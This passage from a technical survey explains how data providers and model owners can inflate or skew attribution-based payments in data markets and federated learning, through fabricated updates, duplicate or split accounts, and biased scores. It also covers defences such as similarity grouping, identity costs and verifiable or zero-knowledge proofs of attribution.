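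One suggested defense is to check whether the model is at a minimum of the loss. With the false fit of 3.4, the average slope of the loss over the four records is −0.6 instead of 0. This check would work for simple models, but developers usually stop training large networks before they reach a minimum, so a nonzero slope would not prove dishonesty. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the owner trained the model as agreed.

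### One dishonest participant in shared training

In federated learning, several organizations train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameter update to a central server. The server combines the updates and may pay each participant for its estimated contribution. A dishonest participant can invent an update without collecting any useful data.

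Some servers treat an update that resembles the combined result as a large contribution. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes how a participant can exploit this by predicting the next version of the shared model from earlier versions and sending an update that matches the prediction. The paper reports that the attack falsified scores under five methods of measuring contributions, kept the final model accurate, and defeated six countermeasures.

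*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that instead generates a small batch of artificial images, mostly of classes missing from its own data, and adjusts them so that training on them pushes the model in the direction it was already moving. In the main tests, the attacker was the participant that ranked last of ten by Shapley value when everyone was honest. Across three image datasets and three networks, the attack raised its rank to between second and seventh.

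Overall accuracy mostly held up, changing by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points across the nine tests. In the test with the largest improvement, on CIFAR-10, the artificial images may have helped the model learn classes missing from the attacker's data. Some of the extra credit may therefore have been deserved, even though the attacker had collected no new data. A market's rules need to specify whether it pays for synthetic data that improves a model, because attribution scores can't determine whether it should.

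Gao and colleagues also tested a common defence that discards updates far from the rest. The attacker made up at most 2% of the participants the defence flagged, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attacker's update resembled the others by design, while honest participants with unusual data were more likely to stand out. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks worked less well here, because the server scores a participant's combined update rather than each record. The Outlier Attack moved a participant from second place to fifth.

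Participants can also exaggerate the value of their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that existing linear scores are vulnerable to this and proposes a variant called Truth-Shapley that rewards honest participants.

### False identities and copies

A provider can also raise its payment without changing any records. Suppose one company has English sentences, another has their French translations, and a translation model worth $900 needs both. If payments follow Shapley value, each company earns $450. If the first company splits its sentences between two accounts and the model still needs all the data, each of the three accounts earns $300, so the first company receives $600.

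A company can also increase its payment by submitting a copy of its data under another name. Suppose two companies supply identical data, and the model needs only one copy. Each earns $450. If one of them submits a second copy under another name, the three accounts split the $900 equally, and that company receives $600.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use an example like the first to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent gains from false accounts. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls the practice a shell company attack and proposes a group value that resists it when the records stay the same. Valuing each record separately also removes the gain from moving a record between accounts, but it doesn't stop a provider from adding copies.

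Burnat and Davidson group records that appear to be copies, keep a representative of each group, and calculate values for the groups instead of the accounts. They tested this on artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. The table shows one provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would earn honestly.

| Manipulation | Ordinary Shapley value | Groups based on similarity or recorded source | Groups based on true ownership |
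|---|---|---|---|
| Data split among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact or near copies added across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping similar records eliminated the gain from copying records, but not the gain from simply splitting them among three accounts, because the records in those accounts didn't resemble one another. Only knowing who owned the accounts prevented the gain from splitting.

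A looser test for copies can increase what an attacker gains. When Burnat and Davidson lowered the required similarity from 0.99 to 0.85, the payment for a plain split rose to 1.84 times the honest amount. If the system wrongly groups an honest provider's data with data from an attacker's three accounts and pays each account equally, the attacker gets three-quarters of the group's payment instead of half. In a test with many such errors, the payment reached 2.46 times the honest amount, although dividing the money by the number of distinct records reduced the overpayment. The right cutoff depends on the data. Cutoffs of 0.90 or more worked for photographs, and cutoffs of 0.90 or less worked for news text.

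The Banzhaf value, which gives every possible subset of contributors equal weight, can remove the gain from splitting, but the gain returns if the market scales payments up to distribute the full amount. In the translation example, each of the two companies gets $450. If one splits into two accounts, each of the three accounts gets $225, so that company still gets $450 in total. However, the three payments add up to only $675. If the market scales them up to distribute the full $900, each account gets $300 and the company that split gets $600.

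Making accounts expensive to open is a more practical deterrent. In the translation example, the first extra account earns the company $150 and the second only $75 more. If each new account costs $100, the company would lose money by opening the second. Identity checks can impose such a cost, and they may also reveal that several accounts have the same owner.

### What a proof of attribution checks

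*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a way for someone with little computing power to check a model owner's scores. It treats the scores as predictions of how the model would behave if it were trained on different subsets of the data.

An owner could halve every score, and so every payment, and still pass the obvious check, which is to train models on a few random subsets and measure the scores' prediction error. An error of 0.22 may look acceptable to someone who doesn't know that the best possible scores would have an error of 0.022.

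The method therefore also estimates the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve, without finding those scores. The checker sends the owner a list of subsets and random seeds, and the owner trains a model for each. The checker secretly repeats a random sample of these runs. This would probably catch an owner who faked many runs, and a few fakes wouldn't change the estimate much. The checker accepts the scores only if their error is close to the estimated minimum.

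The number of runs the checker needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but reducing the margin of error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many runs. Checking is feasible for small models, but few outsiders could afford even one run for a large language model.

The margin also lets an owner favour a particular provider. If each random subset includes half the records on average, changing the scores from their best values adds the sum of the squared changes to the error. With a margin of 0.01, an owner could raise one score by 0.1, or 1,000 scores by about 0.003 each, for a total of about 3. If typical scores are small, this could move a lot of money to the favoured provider.

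*ZK-Value* uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The providers and the buyer first publish sealed digital fingerprints of their data. The operator then calculates the scores and publishes a proof that they follow from that data and the agreed formula. In tests on 12 datasets, producing a proof took 6 seconds to 38 minutes, and anyone could check it in less than 5 seconds.

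The operator of the hospital market could no longer move 5% of the payout unnoticed. To make the proofs practical, the system uses a simplified Shapley value that counts similar records instead of measuring every distance. The simplified values worked about as well as KNN-Shapley for finding mislabelled records, but were sometimes noticeably worse for finding records with noisy features. The proof also covers only this formula, not influence scores for a neural network.

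Neither method can detect whether a provider altered its records before submitting them. If a hospital seals records changed by something like the Outlier Attack, the proof will correctly confirm the inflated score. The proof will also confirm all three payments if the hospital splits its data among three accounts. Identity checks could expose the accounts but not the altered records.

To check the largest payments, an owner could retrain the model without a provider's data and see whether it gets worse. This could expose a provider whose records earned a lot but contributed little. Like any leave-one-out measure, though, this test would be unfair to an honest provider whose records someone else had copied, because the copies would still be in the training data.
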